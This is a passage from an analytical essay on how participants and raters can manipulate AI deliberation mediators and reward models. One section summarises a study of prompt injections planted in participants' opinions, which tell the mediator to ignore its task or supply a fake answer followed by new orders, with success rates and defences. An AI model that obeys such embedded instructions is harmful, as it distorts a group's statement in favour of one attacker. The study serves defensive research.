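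The same errors can cause an honest text to be counted as a vote for the wrong option. Suppose three people prefer S and two prefer T, and the model has an illustrative 75 per cent chance of predicting each person's preference correctly, independently of the others. S then wins the simulated vote 62 per cent of the time, although it would always win if the predictions were perfect. If one supporter of T writes so bluntly that the model cannot mistake his preference, T's chance of winning rises from 38 to 47 per cent.

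Exaggerating can therefore help a participant even under a rule based on rankings, if overstated opinions are easier to read than balanced ones. If all five wrote that bluntly, S would win every time, so those who keep writing with nuance lose out.

Participants may not be able to reliably influence the predicted ranking just by repeating the wording they want in the statement. Bakker and colleagues compared their reward model with simple methods that picked the longer statement or the one that shared more words with the participant's opinion. The reward model predicted people's preferences better than any of these methods, so it had learned to do more than match words. But the researchers trained it only on pairs of statements that a person rated more than one point apart, so its training included fewer close calls, which are common when the drafts resemble each other.

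Inconsistency in people's own judgments also limits how accurate any prediction can be. Participants in the 2022 study rated every statement twice, and the researchers discarded the ratings of about a third of participants as too inconsistent. It may be unclear whether such a person prefers the statement his misreport produced to the one an honest report would have produced, since he might rate the two differently a few minutes later.

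### Experiments with strategic texts

No published experiment appears to have measured what people gain by writing slanted but otherwise ordinary opinions or critiques for an AI mediator. The closest is in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which inserted strategically designed texts among opinions from a 2023 experiment in the United Kingdom, but those texts were prompt injections. The earlier experiments, which removed an opinion or withheld critiques from the mediator, show that the input matters, but not how much more influence a participant would have had with a false text than with an honest one.

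The existing studies also gave people little opportunity to learn how to manipulate a mediator. Bakker and colleagues told participants to write their personal opinion and said it was fine not to have a strong one. They also recruited new people for every session, so nobody could try a different approach in a later one.

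## Embedded instructions, duplicate statements and extra identities

A strategy-proof voting rule guards only against false ballots. It assumes that the list of candidate statements is fixed, that each person casts one ballot, and that nobody has tampered with the drafts. A participant can violate any of these assumptions without misreporting a preference, by submitting text that a language model follows as an instruction, getting a statement onto the list or keeping it off, or taking part under several names.

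Random dictatorship adopts the favourite of a randomly chosen voter, and no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. But if every draft follows one participant's instruction, whichever draft wins will suit him. If he holds three of the seven ballots, he is three times as likely as any other participant to have a ballot drawn.

### Instructions to the model

A language model receives its task and the material it should work on as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a participant's opinion as part of the task. A mediator cannot remove this risk by blocking participants' text, because it needs that text. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested how often attacks that exploit this weakness change a group statement.

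The researchers took 62 yes-or-no policy questions from the Habermas Machine experiments, along with the opinions people had written. Three small models (LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B Instruct) drafted statements from these opinions. The researchers then replaced one opinion in each group with an attack and had the models draft new statements. A classifier labelled every statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous, and an attack counted as successful if the label changed.

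Some attacks supported the proposal and others criticised it. Some told the model to ignore its task, while others supplied a fake answer, as if the task were finished, and then set a new task. The attacks used five rhetorical strategies: emotional appeals, false authority, invented statistics, claims that the participants could never agree, and direct orders. Gudiño and colleagues distinguish attacks in plain language from machine-readable ones that look more like code, but tested only those in plain language.

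With LLaMA, attacks succeeded in 26 to 39 per cent of cases in most policy areas. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible succeeded most often, in 35 to 52 per cent of cases across the three models. Emotional appeals and invented statistics succeeded in 25 to 32 per cent of cases.

To see who would benefit, the researchers compared the changes with the 2024 manifestos of 15 British parties, none of which took part in the discussions. With LLaMA, the success rate was 41 to nearly 80 per cent for the positions of Reform UK, the Conservatives and the unionist parties, and generally below 27 per cent for other parties' positions. The divide was similar with the other two models. Conservative and unionist positions stood to gain most on green policy, while green, nationalist and progressive parties had relatively high rates of around 40 per cent on democratic rights and social control.

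These rates include changes in directions the attacker did not want, so they do not measure how well an attacker can control the statement. Each attack also replaced a real opinion, and in a group split 3–2, an ordinary paragraph for the other side might have changed the result too. Even without an attack, 57 to 62 per cent of the models' statements failed to match the majority's position, compared with 32 per cent for the Habermas Machine. The researchers excluded those cases, so the success rates cover only questions on which the model had followed the majority. Larger models might be easier or harder to hijack.

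A further test used 26,502 comments by candidates for the Swiss parliament, with each statement based on five to 40 comments. A single attack changed some statements even when more than 30 people had contributed.

The models in these tests wrote one statement each, whereas the Habermas Machine writes 64 drafts and holds elections among them. The drafts are not independent, because the model reads the same instruction every time, so an instruction that works reliably could spoil all 64. If an attack did capture each draft independently 35 per cent of the time, the chance of capturing all 16 in a simulated election would be about one in 20 million, and the election could nearly always choose a clean draft. The reward model is a less useful target, because an instruction in an opinion could distort only the attacker's own predicted ranking.

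### How far the defences help

Gudiño and colleagues combined several defences. A separate model, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, checks each opinion and deletes suspected attacks. The system then replaces each remaining opinion with a label (agree, disagree or ambiguous) and a list of reasons reworded by another model. Finally, the researchers trained LLaMA to count the labels and write a statement that follows the majority.

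The detector caught 99.3 per cent of the attacks in a sample and flagged none of 753 honest opinions. Detection and rewriting together reduced the attacks' success rate to between 1.8 and 11.8 per cent, and the training brought it below 2 per cent. These figures exclude ambiguous statements, and the rates are much higher with them included. When nobody attacked, the defended system's label differed from the original model's in 1.2 to 3.7 per cent of cases.

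The attacks were not designed to beat this defence. Gudiño and colleagues warn that people who can study a detector may find wordings that escape it, and that some attacks may survive the rewriting. Rewriting can also remove nuance or attribute to people reasons they never gave. The detector's instructions forbid any mention of AI, which could be a problem for questions such as the one in the data set about whether to restrict the use of algorithms in hiring.

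Training the model to follow the majority also changes what the mediator does. In a group of odd size, the tally matches the median of the labels, ordered from disagree through ambiguous to agree. A participant with single-peaked preferences over those three results therefore cannot gain by misreporting their label. But the labels determine only which side the statement takes, so the participant can still try to influence the rest of it. A strict majority tally also removes the extra weight that the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave to minorities.

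### Duplicate statements

Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced the study of duplicate candidates in 1987, recalls winning a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues point out in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) that duplicates are even easier to add when the candidates are texts, because anyone can make a near-copy of an existing draft.

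Two statements are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, in either order. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one of the pair doesn't change whether a statement from the pair wins or whether any other statement wins. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) reports that, of the well-known rules Tideman examined, only the single transferable vote (instant runoff when there is one winner) met this standard. He devised ranked pairs in response, and the Schulze method later proved to be independent of clones too.

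Duplicates can split a statement's support. Suppose a group of five uses plurality voting, which counts only first choices. Three members prefer draft A to draft B, so A wins. If someone adds two near-copies of A and each of A's three supporters ranks a different version first, B wins with two votes to one for each version of A.

Under the Borda rule, a duplicate can instead help the original win. Suppose three people prefer B to A and two prefer A to B, so B wins. Someone then adds a slightly worse copy of A, which everybody ranks just below A. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, the three ballots B, A, copy and the two ballots A, copy, B give A 7 points and B 6, so A wins. The copy cannot win, since everybody ranks it below A, but it widens A's lead over B from one point to two on two ballots and leaves B's one-point lead on the other three unchanged.

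The Schulze method resists both tactics because it compares statements in pairs. A clone has the same result as its original against every other statement, so any chain of majorities through the clone could go through the original instead and be just as strong. Adding the clone therefore doesn't change the strength of the strongest chain between any two existing statements. In the first example, every version of A beats B by 3–2, so one of them wins. In the second, B beats both A and A's copy by 3–2 and still wins.

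To handle ties, *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) suggests defining independence of clones by each set of clones' probability of winning. Suppose A and B have tied because of a majority cycle, and a copy of A joins the tie. A random draw among the three statements would raise the chance that some version of A wins from a half to two-thirds. Schulze's own tie-break draws a ballot at random instead. Every ballot ranks A and its copy together, so adding the copy doesn't raise the chance that one of them wins.

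Clones are common in the Habermas Machine's votes. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) analysed 2,581 of these votes, each with five people ranking four statements, and found at least one pair of perfect clones in 36.5 per cent. Random rankings would produce such a pair in 17.3 per cent of cases.

But near-duplicate texts may not be perfect clones, because one voter may care about the clause that distinguishes them. Suppose two people rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them A, C, B. Four of the five place A and B together, so a designer might remove A as a duplicate. A would have beaten both others 3–2, but without it C beats B 3–2 and wins. Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, no level of similarity short of perfect cloning guarantees that removing one of two similar candidates leaves the Schulze method's result unchanged, even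 if one may choose which of the two to remove.

The Schulze method probably does fairly well in practice. When just one of the five voters separated a pair of statements, ranked pairs remained independent in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for plurality and 71 per cent for Borda. Delemazure did not include the Schulze method in this comparison but expects it to behave much like ranked pairs.

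Independence of clones also does not determine which version wins, and a participant may care most about that. If his side's draft is going to win anyway, he may want to add a copy with a stronger final clause. Berker and colleagues show that the Schulze method does not always choose between two clones as the voters would if those were the only options. In an example with 15 voters, eight prefer one clone to the other, yet the method leaves the two tied.

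### Entering or withholding a proposal

A new statement can change which of the others wins even if it resembles none of them. Research on strategic candidacy studies this problem by letting candidates decide whether to stand. Suppose nine people honestly rank three statements under the Schulze method:

- Three rank them A, B, C.
- Four rank them B, C, A.
- Two rank them C, A, B.

If only A and B are on the list, A wins by 5–4. If C is added, B beats C by 7–2 and C beats A by 6–3. B then wins, because its chain of wins to A through C is stronger than A's direct win over B. The four people who like B best therefore gain by proposing C, although C loses. The two people who like C best would do better to withhold it, because proposing it replaces their second choice, A, with their last, B.

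A strategy-proof rule would not solve this. Under random dictatorship, A wins with probability 5/9 against B alone, but only 3/9 once C enters. The four who rank A last therefore still have a reason to enter C.

According to *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (2013), Dutta and colleagues proved that under any procedure that respects unanimity and has no dictator, a candidate can sometimes do better by staying out when all the others stand. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) adds that this result depends on candidates and voters being different people. When some candidates also vote, some procedures without a dictator make it an equilibrium for every candidate to stand.

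Independence of clones gives some protection. Berker and colleagues prove that under a rule with this property, entering is always a candidate's best strategy if candidates prefer winners who are more similar to themselves. But people who propose statements may not have such preferences. In the example, someone whose favourite is B proposes C only to defeat A.

Participants in a Habermas Machine session cannot add statements directly, but they can still influence the list. For instance, they might avoid mentioning a publicity campaign in their opinions in the hope that no draft will propose one, though the model may include one anyway.

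### Habermolt, where agents write and rank

On Habermolt, by contrast, participants' agents can add candidate statements themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* calls it the first public platform of its kind. An agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of their views, and joins discussions while they are away. When Low and colleagues described the platform in May 2026, it had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 17 per deliberation.

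Each agent can read everyone's opinions and propose a statement if it judges that an important position is missing. The platform inserts the new statement at the median place in each agent's existing ranking and runs the Schulze method again. Agents can move the statement up or down later. Low and colleagues call the median an unbiased starting position.

It is neutral only in the sense that it assumes nothing about the statement's quality. A statement that everyone would put first starts too low, and one that everyone would put last starts too high. Suppose five agents have ranked four statements, and agent 5 then adds a statement N and puts it first in its own ranking:

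| Agent | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, N, C, D |
| 2 | C, D, A, B | C, D, N, A, B |
| 3 | A, C, B, D | A, C, N, B, D |
| 4 | B, D, A, C | B, D, N, A, C |
| 5 | B, C, A, D | N, B, C, A, D |

Before the change, A beats each of the others by 3–2 and wins. Afterwards, N beats all four existing statements by 3–2, whatever it contains, even if the other four agents would have ranked it last. N needs only one real supporter because each existing statement is in the lower half of two of the other four rankings. Median insertion therefore favours new statements most when the group is evenly divided.

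The advantage lasts until the other agents rank N themselves, so the best time to add a statement is just before a deliberation ends. The creator of a deliberation can close it manually, so they could add a statement and close the deliberation immediately. A participant might also resubmit a rejected statement in slightly different words. The copy would start in the middle of every ranking even if the original was at the bottom. The Schulze method's protection against clones would not apply, because the two statements would not be next to each other on the ballots.

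It is unclear how quickly agents correct these placements. Each user sets how often their agent returns, and only eight of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking for each agent in each deliberation, which they treat as further evidence that revision is rare. If agents seldom update their rankings, the median placements may last.

Low and colleagues considered a different worry, that trying to win might distort what agents write when they also rank the statements. They compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents, measured by how often it beat a baseline statement, and rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on it. The table gives the range of results for each group of methods, with the GPT judge's scores first and the Claude judge's second.

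| How the statement is produced | Methods | Representativeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes it from all the opinions | 3 | 0.26–0.50; 0.50–0.87 | 1.7–3.9; 1.1–2.9 |
| Agents write and rank, as on the live platform | 2 | 0.57–0.62; 0.88–0.93 | 2.2–2.3; 1.5–1.6 |
| One model writes candidates and agents rank them | 2 | 0.14–0.24; 0.23–0.36 | 1.9–2.3; 1.3–1.8 |
| Agents write from their own user's view, and a separate step selects | 3 | 0.13–0.23; 0.11–0.42 | 1.8–1.9; 1.2–1.5 |

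The live platform's Schulze procedure was the most representative of the ten, and a single model asked to be specific wrote the most actionable statements. Low and colleagues conclude that letting agents write the statements was not the handicap they had expected. But they did not test manipulation. The platform's agents were told to look for common ground, so the comparison does not show what would happen if users told their agents to win.

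The platform's design may also give prompt injections more reach than in the Habermas Machine. Each agent reads the whole pool of statements before ranking it, so an instruction inside one statement could affect many agents' ballots. Agents also read other agents' opinions when they write statements.

### Several identities

A person with extra identities can manipulate even rules that no single voter can manipulate by lying. In the ratings example, the person who wanted a 3 could not lower the median of 3, 6 and 6 by lying. If he registers two more accounts and gives a 3 from each, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls to 3.

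A rule is strongly false-name-proof if nobody can gain by submitting several votes, whether identical or different. This is stricter than strategy-proofness. According to *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025), if people may hold any preferences, only rules that always give the same result are strongly false-name-proof.

Other rules exist when preferences are more limited. For instance, a group could decide on each clause of a statement separately and include it if at least one person wants it, or only if everyone does. Extra accounts then achieve nothing, because one vote already has full effect. But any single participant can insert a clause under the first rule or block one under the second, which few groups would accept.

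Extra identities give a person more influence in a small group than in a large one. Suppose one person and four others vote on a draft, and each of the others is equally likely to support or oppose it. With one vote he gets the result he wants 69 per cent of the time, and with three votes 94 per cent. Among 500 others, three votes raise his chance only from 52 to 55 per cent, but 45 votes, just 8 per cent of the total, raise it to 98 per cent. These figures assume a closely divided group. If the others were split 300–200 against him, he would need 101 votes to win.

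In a group of five, one false member matters a great deal, but an organiser can easily check who the members are. An online group of 500 is harder to check, and one person with a chatbot can write 45 different paragraphs in minutes. Each false account also gives that person another opinion for the model to draft from and another chance to try a prompt injection. On Habermolt, users can connect agents that they run themselves, and Low and colleagues do not describe any check that each agent represents a different person. In a deliberation with 17 agents, someone who controls five of them has 29 per cent of the ballots.

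Organisers can require an official identity document, which makes false accounts harder to create, but this excludes people without documents and may deter those who fear having their opinions linked to their names. Requiring a phone number is less intrusive, but numbers are easier to obtain in bulk, and the requirement excludes people who share a phone. If organisers require a deposit for each account, wealthier people can open more accounts.

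Inviting a random sample from a register prevents strangers from joining under several names, but it also excludes everyone not selected. That exclusion is easier to justify for a citizens' assembly than for an open consultation.

Some of the loss of privacy is avoidable. One body can check identities and give each person a single anonymous token, and another can accept one opinion per token without learning whose it is. This requires that the first body issue no extra tokens and that the two not compare records. Even then, people can sell their tokens or hand them to someone else.

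Organisers might instead look for accounts that write alike, which requires no documents but can be unreliable when AI agents write the text. In one deliberation on Habermolt, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote by themselves began with the same phrase. A filter for similar texts would have flagged many of these agents' users as duplicates, while a person with several accounts could have avoided detection by asking a chatbot to vary the style.

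## Strategic feedback when one reward model is trained on many people

A participant in a session can influence one group statement, but a rater, someone whose rankings help train the reward model, can influence the statements of every later group, including statements on questions the rater never discussed. In the Habermas Machine the same person could do both, because the researchers trained the personalized reward model on participants' rankings. A rater's rankings may no longer matter to his own group by the time they become training data, so a rater who misreports is trying to change how the system treats other people.

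Most research on strategic raters is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots. Raters compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### From comparisons to a Borda count

The reward model assigns each output a number. As in the Habermas Machine, training adjusts these numbers to make the observed choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. This would recover one person's preferences well enough. But developers usually pool the choices of many raters without giving the model data on who made which choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the pooled rewards then rank outputs by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer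 an output to another, averaged over all the other outputs. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of outputs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give every output any score.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give a short proof that a reward model with the best possible fit ranks outputs by Borda count, which is the sum of an output's win shares against all its rivals. At the best fit, the win probabilities that the model predicts for an output add up to the same total as the win shares that raters gave it. If output s has a higher reward than output t, its predicted total is higher, so its actual total must be higher too.

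Pooled training is therefore vulnerable to burial, as Borda is. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30 per cent of raters rank three outputs A, B, C, 45 per cent rank them B, A, C, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. A wins if everyone ranks honestly, but B wins if the second group falsely ranks A last. The table also shows the rewards that Bradley–Terry training would produce, with C's reward fixed at zero.

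| Output | Average win share, honest | Reward, honest | Average win share, A buried | Reward, A buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 1.17 | 42.5% | −0.14 |
| B | 60% | 1.03 | 60% | 0.34 |
| C | 25% | 0 | 47.5% | 0 |

B overtakes A once slightly more than 10 per cent of all raters bury A, so fewer than a quarter of B's supporters need to lie.

Conitzer and colleagues also note that Borda badly violates independence of clones, so an output's reward can depend on how many near-copies of its rivals the raters saw. They suggest having a jury rank the same outputs and combining the rankings with a rule the developer chooses openly. The developer could then replace Borda with a rule that better resists clones and burial, although Gibbard's theorem would still apply.

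### When the reward model reads the rater's opinion

The Habermas Machine's reward model receives the rater's written opinion along with the statement, so it does not pool all raters together. With enough data, it would in effect run a separate Borda count for each group of raters who wrote interchangeable opinions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the model, which in a mediator means any such influence that the rater's written opinion leaves out.

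Training one reward model on many people changes which lies are useful. Suppose a rater who favours compulsory voting describes his view honestly but ranks every compromise last. The model learns that people who write as he does reject compromise, and in later groups it ranks compromise drafts low on their behalf, whether or not they want that. He could also pose as an opponent of compulsory voting and rank the drafts that support it first. If enough raters did this, the model would predict that real opponents like such drafts and fill in their simulated ballots accordingly. Those opponents could correct this only among the four surviving drafts. No published experiment appears to have tried either attack.

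Raters can also influence the generative model, which the researchers trained on statements whose average quality rating exceeded five out of seven. Suppose five people's honest ratings of a statement are 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5, an average of 5.4. If one of the last three gives it a 1 instead, the average falls to 4.6 and the statement drops out of the training data.

### How far one rater can distort the result

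Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse strategic raters in general. Their model has k raters, each of whom labels a fixed set of n comparisons. Every output has d measurable features, and a rater's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θ_dφ_d(s).

Raters share the same features φ, but each has their own weights θ. The training algorithm uses the labels to produce a policy, a rule for what the system outputs in each situation. The algorithm aims for the policy with the highest average reward across raters, while each rater wants the policy that is best by their own weights.

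Honest labels in this model are random and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so a rater who mildly prefers output s to output t picks s only somewhat more often. A rater misreports by labeling as someone with different weights would. He can therefore overstate a preference by answering more consistently than his true weights imply, even though each answer only names one of two outputs.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use small examples to show that two existing methods are not strategy-proof. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises the raters' total reward, with an allowance for estimation error. Suppose one rater cares only about how strongly a statement supports compulsion, and another only about how much spending on turnout it proposes. Statement S scores 0.5 on both features. Statement T scores 0.75 on compulsion and zero on spending. If both raters are honest, S wins with a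 total reward of 1, against 0.75 for T. If the first rater claims to dislike spending as much as he likes compulsion, the reported total for S falls to 0.5 and the total for T stays at 0.75. T then wins, and the first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The second method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the reward of the least satisfied rater, and a rater can manipulate it with a similar lie.

These lies do modest damage, but a single rater can do much more. In a five-person version of another of their examples, four raters each put a weight of 1 on a feature that S has at a strength of 0.99. The fifth cares only about a second feature, which T has at 0.01. T also has a third feature, which nobody cares about, at almost full strength. Honest reports give S a total of 3.96 and T 0.01. If the fifth rater claims a weight of 4 on the third feature, T's reported total rises to about 4.00 and T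 wins. The true total falls from 3.96 to 0.01, and the fifth rater gains only 0.01.

In that example, one person can claim to care as much as the other four combined. A developer could prevent this by rescaling every rater's weights to the same overall size. The earlier lie about spending would still work, though, with T winning by 0.53 to 0.50, so rescaling would not remove the incentive to lie.

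### The k-fold loss

Removing the incentive to misreport altogether can greatly reduce total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best policy's total reward in the worst case. More data does not raise this limit, because it holds even if the algorithm learns every rater's weights perfectly.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an output with its own feature, so raters can have any ranking of the outputs. A strategy-proof training method would then give a strategy-proof voting rule. By Gibbard's theorem on lotteries, the only such rules are mixtures of rules that follow one voter and rules that choose between two fixed candidates.

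Suppose five raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. They share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them, so adopting it gives a total of nearly 5. A rule that follows one rater picks that rater's favourite instead, for a total of about 1. Rules that choose between two fixed candidates are no better, because the proof includes many possible second choices and such rules can rarely select the one the raters share.

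The example is awkward for mediators, whose purpose is to find a text that each person likes almost as much as their own. The bound gets worse as the pool grows, from a factor of five with five raters to a factor of 1,000 with 1,000. If nobody values any output below zero, the bound can't be tightened in general, because random dictatorship with k raters gives each rater at least 1/k of the most they could get, and so achieves at least 1/k of the best total.

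### The pessimistic median

To escape the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the outputs. They assume that the system can set each feature independently of the others, so that the achievable combinations form a box (a hyperrectangle). Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. For each rater separately, find the weights that make his labels most likely. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
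2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights he labelled by.
3. Pick one point from every rater's region and take the median weight on each feature. Repeat this for all possible picks to get a set of possible medians.
4. Score every policy by its reward under the least favourable median in that set.
5. Adopt the policy with the highest score.

If the algorithm knew the weights exactly, honesty would be the best strategy for every rater. Because the features are independent, the best policy pushes each one to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A rater who wants more compulsion gains nothing by claiming a larger weight, since only the sign matters, and cannot get a better result on compulsion by lying about spending.

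But the algorithm has to estimate the weights from a limited number of noisy labels. It may mistake a slightly positive weight for a negative one, and a rater can guard against this by exaggerating. The method is therefore only approximately strategy-proof. With high probability, a rater can gain at most a constant times

κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient κ is small if his comparisons reveal his weights on every feature that any possible policy might affect. Ordinary guarantees for RLHF require this only for the best policy. Here it has to hold for all of them, because a lie could lead to any of them. A rater cannot change κ, since it depends on which pairs he sees and not on how he labels them. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons.

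A second guarantee concerns the quality of the policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

√(d/k) + κ* k √(d/n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as raters join. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant when the number of raters doubles, each of them has to label four times as many pairs.

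The first term is too optimistic. The proof relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which fails if opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60 per cent of raters have a weight of −1 on some feature and 40 per cent have a weight of +3. The average is +0.6, so the total reward is highest when the feature is at its maximum. The median is −1, so the algorithm sets the feature to its minimum, and recruiting more raters does not change this. Convergence to the best policy therefore requires the extra assumption that intense minorities on one side balance those on the other. The argument that raters have little to gain from lying does not depend on that assumption.

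### Would a mediator's training data qualify?

A participant who ranks four drafts supplies six comparisons. If she ranks four drafts before the critique round and four after it, on each of three questions, she supplies 36. With 1,000 such raters and one feature, the factor k√(d/n) is already about 167, far too large to guarantee anything about quality. The limit on a rater's gain is smaller, with a factor of √(1/36), or about 0.17, but a realistic description of a political statement needs many more features. That second factor rises to 1 with 36 features and to 10 with 3,600. The guarantees also treat the labels as independent, and the six comparisons from one ranking are not.

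The ratings are also likely to cover too narrow a range of statements. The mediator writes drafts to suit one group, so they may differ in tone and emphasis but hardly at all on the points that divide the public. Someone who has compared four statements that mildly oppose compulsion has revealed little about how she would judge a statement in favour of it. Developers could give raters deliberately varied statements, but they would then be asking about texts that no mediator would propose.

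The box assumption is doubtful for prose, because a statement cannot endorse heavy fines for abstaining and also fully defend the right to abstain. The assumption of fixed, known features is also a problem, because a language model learns its features partly from the raters' own data, which gives raters another way to influence the result. The algorithm must also know which labels come from the same person. Otherwise, anyone who rates under several names can shift the median.

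Finally, the method produces one policy for everybody, but a personalized reward model has to predict how people disagree. Taking the median of all raters' weights would remove the differences that the simulated election depends on. A developer could instead take medians among raters with similar opinions, but each median would be calculated from fewer people.

### Lotteries and limits on the gain

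The population-proportional method of Kim and colleagues leaves some incentive to lie but limits what a group can gain by lying. For each output, the method calculates the share of raters who prefer it to the rival against which it does worst. It then draws an output at random, with probabilities proportional to these shares. In the example with A, B and C, the shares are 55, 45 and 25 per cent, so B wins with probability 36 per cent. If B's supporters all bury A, A's share drops to 30 per cent and B's probability rises to 45 per cent, which equals the group's share of raters. Under Borda, the same lie raised B's probability from 0 to 100 per cent.

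In general, a group that makes up a share w of the raters cannot raise the probability of its favourite above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting. For a group of 45 per cent this limit is 72.5 per cent, which is much looser than the example. The guarantee is also weaker than strategy-proofness because it limits only how over-represented a group can become, judged by its first choice. It does not stop an individual from gaining by misreporting, or from lying to help a second choice.

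Kim and colleagues tested the idea on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A manipulating group raised its favourite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF, and by 0.09 points under a version of their method. The most proportional version was fairer but chose less popular films, which beat a randomly chosen one in 60 per cent of comparisons, against 78 per cent for RLHF. Another drawback is that a mediator using the method would return C a fifth of the time in the example, although 75 per cent of raters put C last.

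Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a system that chooses between two responses to each of many queries. They show that a separate vote on each query is strategy-proof if the vote counts only which response each rater prefers and each rater's overall satisfaction is the sum of their satisfaction on the individual queries. They assume that raters report their preferences directly, which leaves out the estimation errors that affect the pessimistic median.

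They also find that pooled RLHF approaches random dictatorship, which is strategy-proof, if raters always pick the response they prefer and everyone is equally likely to label any query. This is compatible with the result about Borda because the two results concern different uses of the same fitted model. If the system samples responses with the fitted probabilities, each rater controls only a small contribution to those probabilities and does best by answering honestly. If it always returns the output with the highest reward, a small change in the totals can change the winner, so raters can again benefit from burial. A mediator that has to return one group statement is closer to the second case. Sampling also cannot reproduce random dictatorship among three or more statements because, as Kim and colleagues prove, pairwise data do not determine how many people rank each statement first.

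### Why honesty pays in the Alignment Game

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a model of endlessly repeated training, neither the developer nor the users can ever end up better off by misreporting their preferences. In each round, the developer, called the Owner, selects some of the model's outputs and retrains the model on them. The users, treated as a single agent called the Public, then choose which of the new outputs to share, and these join the data for the next round.

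This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because the model has a dictator, the Owner. In every case that Falahati and colleagues analyse, the surviving outputs are the ones the Public likes best among the Owner's favourites. The Owner therefore always gets a favourite and has no reason to lie. The Public can only choose among outputs that are equally good for the Owner, so it does best to choose honestly. Economists call this a serial dictatorship.

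This result thus depends on the Owner's priority. If the two selections counted equally in every round and each side chose from a large pool, the output with the highest sum of the two rewards would remain, and both sides could gain by exaggerating their preferences. An experiment with the language model GPT-2 does not show whether the Owner's priority or equal influence fits better. The Owner preferred shorter responses than the Public, and response length settled at about four words. This could be either a compromise or the Owner's choice, because the paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The experiment did not test misreporting.

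Treating the Public as one agent also leaves out a mediator's main difficulty, that raters disagree with each other. The model better describes the relation between a developer who filters the training statements and users who can react only to what is left.

### Paying for honest feedback

Payments offer another way around the impossibility theorems, because a rater then cares about money as well as the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two kinds of payment scheme. One adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, under which each person pays for the harm his report causes to the others. In the example about compulsion and spending, the first rater's lie replaced S with T and lowered the second rater's reward by 0.5. If the first rater has to pay 0.5, his reward of 0.75 falls to 0.25, less than the 0.5 he would get by reporting honestly and paying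 nothing.

The calculation works only if people can put a monetary value on a policy and are willing to pay. Developers normally pay raters, and few raters would accept a job in which they owed money for influential answers. In a public deliberation, the scheme would also let wealthier people buy influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical and designed their method to work without them.

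Another family of mechanisms pays raters for answers to questions that have no verifiable truth. Output agreement pays two raters when they give the same answer. Peer prediction pays a rater according to how well his answer predicts another's. The Bayesian truth serum also asks him to guess how many others will agree, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Output agreement puts raters with minority views at a disadvantage. If 80 per cent of raters prefer S, someone who prefers T will match a random colleague 20 per cent of the time if he answers T and 80 per cent of the time if he answers S. The more elaborate schemes try to correct for this, but all of them mainly give careless raters a reason to make an effort. A rater who wants to steer the model will ignore a payment smaller than what the result is worth to him.

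Developers can also give reliable raters more influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a scheme by Hao and Duan that gives more weight over time to the most accurate rater. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a quality signal for filtering and weighting feedback from ordinary, unvetted users. These methods suit questions with better and worse answers. On a question like compulsory voting, though, a filter that measures quality by agreement with others could misclassify people who sincerely hold a minority view as bad raters.

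### Do raters have the motive and the influence?

According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators are strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule. Probably few of them understand it. No study appears to have measured how often paid annotators misreport to steer a model, so the concern is based on theory. Annotators on a typical project work for a fee, do not know which groups will use the system, and never see what effect their labels had.

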